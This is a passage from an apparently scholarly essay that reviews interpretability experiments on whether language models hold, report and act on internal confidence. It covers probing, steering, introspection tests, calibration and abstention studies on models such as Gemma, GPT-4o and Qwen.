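Entropy neurons are a good candidate for an isolated graded state. Their activity varies with how much the model should hedge, and it affects the next word. But because these neurons are in the last layer, what they add can't reach later positions. No reminder in the prompt could change that, so the state is isolated rather than neglected. The weights that the visual system gives to disparity and texture seem to be isolated in a similar way.

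The information that drives these neurons may be less isolated. In GPT-2 Small, the hedging neuron responds to attention heads in the middle layers that detect repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of these heads, the neuron's activity fell almost to its level before the repetition. Later positions can read what the middle layers produce, so in other tasks a model could use the fact that a passage repeats itself, even though it cannot use the resulting adjustment.

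### Automatic and flexible uses of one fact

Anthropic's researchers found a similar division for information unrelated to confidence. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language. While the model processed a question about the passage, they replaced the direction in its activations that makes it more likely to output "Spanish" with the one for "French".

The model then answered that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages, so the model's continuation in Spanish did not depend on the representation it used to answer the questions.

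Line length gave a different result. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no number words appeared in its activations. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number words did appear, and the model answered "46". Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

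A question was enough to make the line length available, so it had been neglected rather than isolated. A model's confidence could likewise guide its choice of words but be unavailable for anything else until a task requires it. These experiments make this a realistic possibility, but they do not show that confidence works this way.

### What probes recover

Researchers have also looked for belief-like states directly, by training probes on the residual stream. In early work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two methods for detecting whether a model represents a statement as true, and both failed to generalise in very basic ways.

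In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report better results. They trained probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, and assessed them by the four conditions from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Large models distinguished truth from falsehood well. Probes trained on varied data worked consistently across subjects, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads.

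Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes to propositions on some standard philosophical accounts of belief. This is good evidence that models contain more than a ranking of next words. But the use condition is weaker than integration, and a direction that separates true statements from false ones doesn't necessarily measure the model's confidence in them.

Other probes target confidence itself. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used probes to predict whether a forecasting model's final answer would be right. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, the probes gave a correct forecast a higher score than an incorrect one about 76 percent of the time. They worked best in layers 19 to 24 of 36. If the information forms there, the dozen or more layers that follow could still use it at later token positions.

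This internal confidence overlaps with the token probability but does not seem to be identical to it. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) describes probes that predict an answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the model's own probability for that answer. At best, they explained only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in this difference. No probe could explain all of it, because even someone who knew that an answer had exactly a 70 percent chance of being right could not tell whether it was right.

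*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides evidence that activations can also contain probabilities that the next-token distribution leaves out. The models read sequences of symbols from 40 artificial processes that move at random between hidden states. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each hidden state. Two different sets of these probabilities can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Probes recovered more about the hidden states from the activations than the next-token predictions alone could account for.

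### Whether the network uses what probes find

A probe can be accurate and still pick out a direction that the network ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens with ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear probe. If the directions in the activations are uncorrelated with each other, the probe gives each one the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

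Here cov is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the quantity the probe should read, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction, and $n$ is the number of examples. The penalty $\lambda$ is zero for ordinary least squares. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the direction that hardly varies gets 20 times the weight of the other. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1.

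They tested this with the birth years of famous people in the open model Llama-2-7B. For pairs of people born in different decades, they replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with the other's, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. The unpenalised probe read birth years most accurately, but replacing the activation along its direction left the average squared error at 13.7, the same as with no replacement. With a suitable penalty, the error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained specifically to change the prediction.

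This weakens the result about hidden states, since those probes also used ordinary least squares. They were accurate on held-out data, but Emneby and colleagues point out that a direction can stay correlated with a quantity in new data even if the network never uses that direction. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes penalised probes that predict how often a model answers a question correctly, but chooses the penalty by how well the probe predicts. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing it by the effect of interventions.

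Even a sound probe may not give the best direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared several directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, adjusting the steering strength so that each direction disturbed unrelated text equally. The direction that best detected a concept was never the one that best changed the model's behaviour. A weak steering effect is therefore poor evidence that the network does not use a concept, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction.

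Several studies do find clear effects. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study of truth directions pushed models from "true" to "false" and from "false" to "true", which is more specific evidence than a probe's accuracy. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering switched models' labels in almost all cases, except in Qwen. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2-7B along a learned direction for correctness shifted its results on 617 questions by 9.1 percentage points, while two controls, a random direction and one at right angles to the learned direction, had no significant effect.

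It is less clear that a single state has this effect across subjects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), steering along most directions from a single domain made models more truthful, but steering along the direction common to all the domains made them less truthful. The effects were minimal when the model had favoured the wrong answer, and much larger when it had already given the right answer a high probability. Steering thus seems to have strengthened existing preferences more than it changed which answer the model favoured.

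Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to match internal directions with beliefs are too fragile to show whether models have beliefs. The gap between probing and steering gives their argument some support. But an intervention that changes what a model does is partly a test of behaviour, and it can help identify which state is responsible. The more serious limitation is that most of these tests measure one kind of behaviour, such as labelling statements as true or false. A single state would meet Evans's standard only if changing it also affected the model's stated confidence, decisions and further reasoning.

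## Whether a model can report its own probabilities

Most speakers cannot state the rules of their grammar, but they can tell whether a sentence sounds right, and Stich supposes that the stored rules help to produce this judgment. A language model typically gives "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than "The keys is on the table", and it can say which is better English when asked. If its answers draw on its probabilities, it has at least the limited access to those probabilities that speakers have to their grammatical rules.

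### Asking about grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for this kind of access in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that were nearly identical, only one of which was grammatical. Their direct measure of a model's preference was the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences:

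$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives the sentence with "are" 100 times the probability of the one with "is", the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by about 4.6. For the second measure, the researchers asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers. They used eight wordings and showed the sentences in both orders.

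Every model did better than chance on both measures. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked, and smaller ones did better on the direct measure. But the two measures often gave different results for the same pair. Their agreement beyond chance was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the 294 pairs on which the models differed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

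Even a weak correlation between a model's answers and its probabilities could come from some access to those probabilities. To check, Song and colleagues compared each model's answers with the probabilities of other models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's, by more than the similarity of the two models would predict. The researchers found no such advantage. They got the same result when they asked models to choose between two words to continue a text, using Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The last two are useful because they have no correct answer that could make all the models agree.

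Comparing near twins is a weak test by itself. Suppose a model's answers correlate with its own probabilities at 0.20, and those probabilities correlate with its twin's at 0.95. Even if the model reads only its own probabilities, its answers will correlate with the twin's probabilities at about 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, which is hard to distinguish from 0.20. Less similar models provide a better test because the difference between the two correlations should be larger. In that test too, a model's own probabilities predicted its answers no better than another model's did once the researchers controlled for similarity.

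### What the null result leaves open

The grammar questions were about English, not about the model. Someone who often says "between you and I" can still judge that it is incorrect, and this would not show that they are unaware of their own habits. Likewise, a model that knows English well should sometimes make judgments that differ from its own probabilities.

An experiment on emphasis illustrates how a model's answers about sentences can differ from the probabilities it assigns to them. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on pairs such as "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Only the first is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" All the models did better than chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the sentences. Several of the larger ones did even better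 when asked which sentence was better, and the best model chose correctly 95.3 percent of the time.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely use capitals or bold type for emphasis unprompted. Both sentences are therefore improbable as outputs, which makes their probabilities harder to compare. This doesn't matter when the model is asked about the sentences, because it only has to read them. If this explanation is right, marking the emphasis with random symbols should make the probability measure perform even worse. It did, and the number of cases in which asking worked significantly better rose from five to twelve.

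Pasternak points out that Song and colleagues' conclusion rests on null results. He suggests that asking a model for a judgment may test something like comprehension, while measuring its probabilities tests something like production. A model could then have two bodies of linguistic knowledge, each useful for its own task, which would explain the low correlations between the two measures even if both are valid. But it would also mean that the probabilities have little influence on the model's explicit judgments, as we would expect if they were inferentially isolated.

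Some experiments suggest that models have special access to themselves. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, and found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues object that the experiment did not control for how similar the models were to begin with. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

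Training a model to answer questions can also enable it to predict its own answers correctly. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B to use randomly chosen words as the first or second word of its answers to 500 questions. The model could then predict those words, although it had not been trained to make such predictions. The training had linked each question to a word, and the model could reuse that link without using the probability it would give the word, so a correct prediction of an output does not by itself show that a model is reporting a probability.

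### When a model works out its confidence

A question about confidence is closer to what we want to know, because it at least asks about the model's own answer. In the study that included their steering test on Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues compared two hypotheses about how a model answers such a question:

- The model works out its confidence on request. It looks back at the question and the answer only once someone asks how sure it is.
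- The model evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves it if someone asks.

In the main experiments, the prompt contained a trivia question, the answer the model had given earlier, a newline, and instructions to choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its choice.

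A position in a transformer cannot draw on later positions, so the activations at the newline cannot reflect the instructions that follow it. If those activations already contain a level of confidence, the model computed it before the request. However, the prompt opened with a statement that the model would see a question and its own earlier answer, which may suggest that an evaluation is coming.

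Kumaran and colleagues intervened at several positions in three ways. For steering, they took the average difference between the activations for 25 answers the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflected stated confidence, not accuracy. They then added or subtracted this vector while the model processed new questions.

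For patching, the researchers replaced the words of the answer with an average over other answers, so that the model no longer had information about what it had answered. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer to see how much of the confidence came back. For noising, they left the answer intact and replaced the activations at one position with an average.

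| Position | Steering | Patching | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Newline just after the answer | Strong effect, mostly in layers 21–25 | Partial recovery, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption |
| Next token after the newline | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Final colon, before the stated confidence | Strong effect, mostly in layers 30–35 | Nearly full recovery in late layers | Partial disruption |

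At layer 25, restoring the newline recovered 24 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. The effects at the newline also appeared in earlier layers than those at the final colon, as they should if the model first stores a confidence level and then retrieves it.

The researchers copied the activations at the newline from one question to the same place in another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence the model stated for a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Both effects were larger than the disruption from swapping between two equally confident answers. This suggests that the newline contained more than a summary of the answer. If it had contained only a summary, the swap should have caused some general disruption, however confident the model had been about the first question.

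### How the confidence reaches the report

The researchers then traced the route that information about confidence takes by stopping some positions from attending to others. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When the final colon could not attend to the question or the answer, the digit changed in about 10 percent of trials, no more than in a control condition. When the colon could not attend to the newline, the digit changed in about 21 percent. When the newline could not attend to the answer, the digit changed in about 20 percent, and most of this effect occurred several layers earlier. Information about confidence seems to pass from the answer to the newline, and then to the final colon.

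With the longer prompt, stopping the final colon from attending to the newline had no effect, but stopping every later position from attending to it changed the stated confidence in 20 percent of trials. Information from the newline can probably reach the colon through the instructions, which are more than a hundred tokens long.

These experiments are strong evidence that the model evaluates its answer before anyone asks it to, but weaker evidence that it does nothing more when asked. In the longer prompt, the instruction tokens, which come after the request has begun, can also attend to the answer. Half of the confidence ratings changed when no later position could attend to the last token of the answer, and 20 percent still changed when only the newline could. The newline therefore carries much of the relevant information but perhaps not all of it, and Kumaran and colleagues describe stored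 confidence as the dominant mechanism but not the only one.

The smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar pattern, as did Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping worked at the newline, but noising had no effect there. Probes could read the model's confidence from many points in its written reasoning, especially the end, so the model could probably still retrieve the information from there when noising disrupted it at the newline.

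### How little the token probabilities explain

The stored state could still be a copy of the token probabilities. Similarly, a person's sense of certainty might be only the strength of the signal that produced their decision, which neuroscientists call a first-order account of confidence. On a second-order account, a separate process evaluates the decision, perhaps using information that wasn't used to make it. Only a system with such a process can choose an answer and then recognise that it is probably wrong.

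To compare these accounts, Kumaran and colleagues calculated six measures from the log probabilities of the answer's tokens: the average, lowest, highest and spread, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, the six measures explained 10 percent of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. The activations at the newline explained a further 38 percent.

The comparison was slightly unequal because the token probabilities came from the run in which the model wrote its answers, while the activations came from the later run in which it rated them. The two prompts differed, since the first put the confidence instructions before the question, and the model's ratings in the two runs correlated at only 0.63. Coming from the same run as the ratings could therefore have given the activations an advantage. But this does not explain the low figure for token probabilities, because the average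 log probability explained even less of the variance in ratings from its own run (4.9 percent) than in ratings from the later run (8.4 percent).

Token probabilities and stated confidence both contain information about accuracy. A right answer had a higher average log probability than a wrong one 75 percent of the time, and the corresponding figure for stated confidence was 71 percent. But the overlap between the two measures is small, so knowing one tells us little about the other. Stated confidence could help predict whether an answer is right without being a report of the token probabilities.

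The interventions at the colon before the answer support the same conclusion. The final activations at that position produce the probabilities for the answer's first token. If the model later reported its confidence by using those activations, changing them should have changed the report, but steering, patching and noising did not change it. A probe could predict about 20 percent of the variance in stated confidence from the colon, compared with about 75 percent from the newline, so some relevant information was present at the colon, but the report did not seem to depend on it.

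The token probability may still have some influence. The Magistral result and the attention experiments with the longer prompt both show that removing information from one place can have no effect when there is another copy elsewhere. In addition, the colon before the answer produces only the first token's probability, and many answers have several tokens. Steering at the first token of the answer also had no effect. Steering at the last token did have an effect, but that position is hard to interpret because it contains part of the answer as well as any evaluation of it.

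The most likely explanation is that Gemma separately estimates how well the answer fits the question, and that its stated confidence draws mainly on this estimate. The token probability could then be largely isolated from report even though the estimate, which is also a graded state, is not. The estimate would be a better candidate for a credence, since it is available before anyone asks about it. But its connection with report is only one connection, like the itch in Davies's example. Whether the estimate also affects a model's decisions to abstain is a further question.

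The estimate also doesn't have to involve any special knowledge of the model. A teacher can judge how well a student's answer fits a question without access to the student's mind. The model in these experiments read its own earlier answer as text, and it might evaluate another system's answer in the same way. If so, "I am 80 percent sure" would be a judgment about the answer rather than a reading of the probability with which the model produced it.

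### Where reports go wrong

If models contain good information about their accuracy, their frequent overconfidence is puzzling. Part of the explanation may be that this information doesn't affect the confidence they state. Miao and Ungar, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, predicted accuracy correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

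The cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions was below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. This suggests that the network represents its likely accuracy separately from the confidence it will state. But separate representations can still be correlated, as height and weight are in a medical table that lists them in separate columns. So even a right angle between the directions wouldn't show that accuracy has no influence on stated confidence.

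The prompt also affected how closely the two directions aligned. Miao and Ungar calculated the directions in a second way, from the average difference between high and low values. When they asked the model only to rate its confidence, the cosine rose to 0.26 in one layer. When they also asked it to solve the problem, the cosine fell to −0.63 in another, so the directions were partly opposed. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is misleading because the request to solve the problem changed the directions before the model had written any reasoning. The prompt asked for the confidence rating before the solution, and the researchers took the activations before the model had written anything.

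Steering along the direction for stated confidence could move Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on mathematics problems from 45 percent down to 18 or up to 86. The researchers then used the first probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question and steered the stated confidence towards that estimate. Calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama and from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral-7B.

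This shows that the information needed for a good report is present, but not that the model can use it, since an outside program read the estimate and adjusted the activations.

Other components seem to push stated confidence upwards. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers from two 3-billion-parameter models and replaced each one in the conversation with the right answer. Surprisingly, this sometimes made the model much less confident. They used these cases to find the parts of the network that had supported the high confidence in the wrong answer.

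Zhao and colleagues found a small set of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, mostly in the middle and late layers, that act at the last position before the model states its confidence. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6 percent of the total, eliminated 74 to 79 percent of the preference for high numbers over low ones in the cases studied. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight of the ten most important components on one set of questions were also among the top ten on two others. They conclude that these components respond to the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

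Weakening them improved calibration considerably. On questions about facts of varying popularity, the calibration error of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 0.49 to 0.11, although the improvement on multiple-choice exam questions was much smaller. Lower calibration error does not guarantee that the reports are more informative. A model that is right 20 percent of the time could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 20 percent confidence after every answer, without distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

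The upward push is compatible with a stored evaluation, because the newline could contain an estimate that varies from answer to answer while later components raise the figure the model writes. That figure would be higher than the estimate but would still depend on it. Since confidence can't exceed 100 percent, a strong push would squeeze many different estimates into the range just below that limit, making stated confidence a poor guide to the estimate even though the estimate affects it.

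### Noticing changes to the activations

The evidence so far has concerned one kind of report. A general ability to report their own states would make it less surprising if models could also report their token probabilities. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect changes researchers make to their activations. The researchers showed a model ten labelled words and either added a vector associated with some concept to the activations at one of the words or made no change. The text was the same either way. The model had to name the position of the change or answer "none".

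| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when there was no change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would have been right 10 percent of the time. The models could not have got the answer from the text, so they must have had some access to their activations. Adding random vectors of the same size did not work, so the size of the disturbance was not enough by itself.

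The ability was fragile, however. The researchers had selected the 300 concepts for which each model did best in earlier trials. The results also depended heavily on the labels, with Llama naming the right position 72 percent of the time when the labels were digits in the usual order but 36 percent when the digits were shuffled. With shuffled digits, it also reported a change in most of the trials that had none.

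Zou and colleagues traced these reports to two groups of attention heads. A group in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it names. When the researchers reset the middle-layer group to its normal activity, the models usually answered "none", even if the later heads still had information about the position. So information about an internal state can reach heads that affect the report and still not appear in it.

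These results have limited relevance to ordinary probabilities. Critics of earlier experiments of this kind, including Singh and colleagues, argue that the models may only be detecting that something is abnormal. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change still counts as introspection if the report depends on the change in the right way. Even if they are right, noticing something unusual is easier than reading the value of a normal state. A person may feel a sudden stomach pain but have no idea how acidic their stomach usually is. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests eight models with up to 15 billion parameters, warns that reports of imposed changes provide only indirect evidence about ordinary computation.

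### Asking for the number itself

A more direct approach is to ask a model what probability it gave a particular token. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that ordinary training gives models no feedback on such questions. A child learns to tell where their arm is partly by looking at it, but a model never compares a report about its activations with the activations themselves.

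Geiping provided that feedback. The training questions asked for the probability of the token that came next at some point in the conversation, the entropy of the whole distribution, or the most likely token that did not appear. Others asked which of several specialised subnetworks a layer had used. The training program read the correct answers from the activations as the network ran. The main model, with 8 billion parameters, learned to answer most types of question with some success, but never learned to report how a layer had divided the weight among its subnetworks.

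A model could answer accurately without reading the original state. The exact token probability depends on what the last layer adds, so it cannot reach later positions. A trained model could rely on an earlier version of the prediction, formed before the last layer, or it could look at the text again and work out what it would probably have predicted. Geiping allows the information to take any route inside the network, but requires the report to change when the state changes naturally, even if the text stays the same. A report worked out from the text alone would not meet this condition. The training discouraged simple guessing by giving less weight to questions whose answers were predictable from the token alone. Where training changed a model's internal states, its reports mostly matched the new states rather than the old ones.

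The best way to tell whether a model is reading its own state or working out the answer from the text is to keep the text the same and let the state vary. This sometimes happens by accident when two subnetworks are almost tied, because tiny rounding differences can then decide which one a layer uses, depending on whether the program processes one conversation or several at once. In these cases, the trained model usually named one of the two, but it was right about which one the layer had used only as often as chance. When Geiping deliberately changed which subnetwork was used, some of the models did better than chance, although not when the replacement was completely random. The reports may therefore depend partly on the state and partly on what the text makes likely.

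Training of this kind also changes the network's weights, and may build a connection between the probability and the report that was not there before. Success after training would therefore not show that the original model already had this connection and failed to use it. It does suggest that a transformer can make approximate information about its probabilities available for report if it is trained to do so.

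## Whether internal confidence controls answering and abstaining

A model could report its confidence accurately without using it to decide what to do. One of the simplest decisions is whether to answer a question. People and animals skip perceptual questions more often when they are likely to be wrong. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether language models do something similar.

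They gave 1,000 factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They also tried Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions. Each question came with a correct answer and three wrong ones, which ranged from plausible to absurd. One question asked who received a 2010 engineering award, and the options included "Golden Gate". The experiment had four phases.

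### Confidence with no way to abstain

In the first phase, the model had to choose one of four options by writing its number. The researchers took the probability of that number as the model's confidence. They measured this before introducing an option to abstain because the options' probabilities sum to 1. With abstaining on the list, a strong tendency to abstain would have lowered the probability of every answer, so the confidence measure would have partly reflected the decision it was meant to predict.

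The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the logits by a temperature that gave good calibration on another 1,000 questions. This temperature was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek. Suppose only two options are serious candidates, and their logits differ by 4 on one question and 8 on another. The raw probabilities of the favoured option are 0.982 and 0.9997, which are hard to tell apart. At a temperature of 4.1, they become 0.73 and 0.88.

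This rescaled confidence predicted abstention much better than the raw probability did. For GPT-4o, a statistical model with the rescaled confidence and several controls had a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of the share of variance explained) of 0.153, compared with 0.063 when the raw probability replaced the rescaled confidence and 0.044 with the controls alone. GPT-4o computes the logits behind the rescaled confidence but never the rescaled confidence itself, so the results are evidence more about the information in the logits than about the token probability.

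### Free abstention

In the second phase, the researchers repeated the questions and added abstaining as a fifth option. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had a correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 64 to 69 percent.

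Kumaran and colleagues described GPT-4o's choices with a logistic curve, in which the probability of abstaining falls smoothly as confidence rises. They put the midpoint, where the model abstains half the time, at about 77 percent confidence. With their slope of −4.87, the rule is

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4.87(C - 0.77)}}$$

where $C$ is the confidence from the first phase. At a confidence of 0.9, the exponent is 0.63 and the probability of abstaining is about 35 percent. At 0.5, the exponent is −1.31 and the probability is about 79 percent. GPT-4o thus seems to have a soft threshold, with no level of confidence at which it suddenly switches from abstaining to answering.

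The midpoint is less certain than the slope. The published coefficients for the curve based on confidence alone give a midpoint of 56 percent, which would make the two probabilities 16 and 58 percent. With either midpoint, higher confidence makes abstention much less likely.

The researchers also considered whether models abstain on certain kinds of question regardless of their confidence. They measured each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. They measured how closely Wikipedia text matched each question, and used a separate language model to summarise the question's meaning as ten numbers. For GPT-4o, a typical difference in confidence had about nine times as much effect on whether it abstained as a typical difference in any of these measures.

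These controls make it unlikely that abstention depends only on the topic or difficulty of a question. They do not address a simpler explanation, that abstaining is one more option competing for the next token. Suppose the logit for "5", the abstain option, is always 10. On an easy question the best answer has a logit of 12, so the model answers, and on a hard one it has a logit of 9, so the model abstains. Low confidence would then predict abstention even if the network used the scores only to pick the next token and no part of it compared confidence with a threshold.

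However, the option probabilities do not seem to fully explain abstention. Verbal confidence, which the researchers asked for separately after the first phase, improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer in the first phase also improved the prediction, even after the researchers accounted for verbal confidence and the probabilities of all four options. These activations therefore contained relevant information that the answer probabilities did not capture, before the model could abstain.

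### Steering towards an answer

The third phase applied activation steering to Gemma 3 27B on 500 of the questions. To build the steering vector, the researchers ranked questions from the second phase by the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. They then took the average activations for 25 questions with a large difference and subtracted the average activations for 25 with a small difference. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly.

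Gemma answered more often when this vector was added and abstained more often when it was subtracted. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40 of the 62-layer network, abstention fell from 66.5 percent with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent, even though it answered far more questions.

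This is clear evidence that activations in the middle of the network influence whether Gemma abstains, but weaker evidence that they represent confidence. In the high group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the low group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups therefore differed in how close Gemma was to abstaining as well as in how confident it was about the answer. A vector that represented only "choose 5" or "be cautious" would also separate them.

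Kumaran and colleagues tried to settle this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They attributed 67.1 percent of the effect to confidence shifting from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2 percent to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention.

The 67.1 percent shows much less than it appears to. Gemma always wrote the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when "5" was more probable than every real answer. The researchers measured redistributed confidence as the change in the gap between the most probable real answer and "5", and the sign of that gap determined whether Gemma answered or abstained.

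Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.37 and abstaining has a probability of 0.25, the averages without steering. If steering changes these to 0.30 and 0.32, the gap goes from 0.12 to −0.02 and Gemma abstains, whatever the steering vector represents. Steering had to change the probabilities of the options to change Gemma's choices. The analysis confirms that it did, but cannot show that an earlier state of confidence drove the decision.

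A vector built from the first phase, which had no fifth option, would have been a better test. The researchers preferred the second phase because steering vectors usually work best in the setting they come from. That is a sensible way to get a strong effect, but it makes the effect harder to interpret.

### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to judge privately how likely its answer was to be right, then to give the answer if that probability was above a threshold and otherwise write "5" to ask for advice. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The model wrote only a single number, so it could not write out its confidence and then reason from what it had written.

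For each model, the researchers estimated the threshold at which it would be equally likely to answer and abstain, given its confidence from the first phase. If a model followed the instruction perfectly, this threshold would equal its confidence, so each extra point of confidence would raise the threshold by one point. The last column of the table gives the actual increase.

| Model | Free abstention rate | Confidence at which it abstained half the time | Rise in threshold per point of confidence |
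|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 1.49 |

Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight compared with the threshold. Suppose it is 80 percent confident on a question of average difficulty, and the prompt tells it to answer if it is more than 70 percent confident. It should answer, but under the fitted rule it would abstain about 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o made a different mistake. At 50 percent confidence, it would usually abstain even when told to answer at any confidence above 0 percent. DeepSeek's choices followed the rule only loosely, despite its seemingly near-perfect figure of 1.05. With the threshold 40 points above the level at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, it would still answer about a quarter of the time.

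Despite these errors, the fourth phase is better evidence of integration than the second or third. A fixed tendency to write "5" when no answer stands out would be enough to produce free abstention. With instructed thresholds, the same level of confidence should lead to an answer under one instruction and to abstention under another, so the confidence information has to combine with the threshold in the prompt. The confidence measure also came from the first phase, before the model was given any threshold. For GPT-4o, adding this measure to a statistical model that already included the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241. For Gemma, it raised the figure only from 0.342 to 0.368.

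But competition between options could also explain some of this. A higher threshold in the prompt might make "5" more probable, while low confidence makes the real answers less probable. Together, these effects would produce roughly the observed pattern without the model comparing its confidence with the threshold. This could be checked by reversing the instruction, so that the model should answer only when its confidence is *below* the threshold. A model that could use its confidence flexibly would then abstain on the easy questions, whereas simple competition would still favour abstaining on the hard ones.

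The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal for Gemma. With the prompt that worked for the other models, it abstained less than 5 percent of the time at thresholds below 80 percent. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100 percent. This ensured a large effect of the threshold but not of confidence, so the effect of confidence still counts as evidence. The paraphrase's success also suggests that Gemma was able to follow the instruction but did not do so under the original wording.

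Even a model that applied the thresholds perfectly would be using its confidence in only one way. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure is still doing something like what Evans's rat does when it avoids the poisoned food. The thresholds make the model's avoidance adjustable, as the rat's may not be, but they do not show that the model could use the same confidence to place a bet or choose what to look up.

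### Answering first and committing later

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) separated answering from abstaining so that the two did not compete. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that it could later abstain. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The study tested eight models, four of which reasoned in writing before answering.

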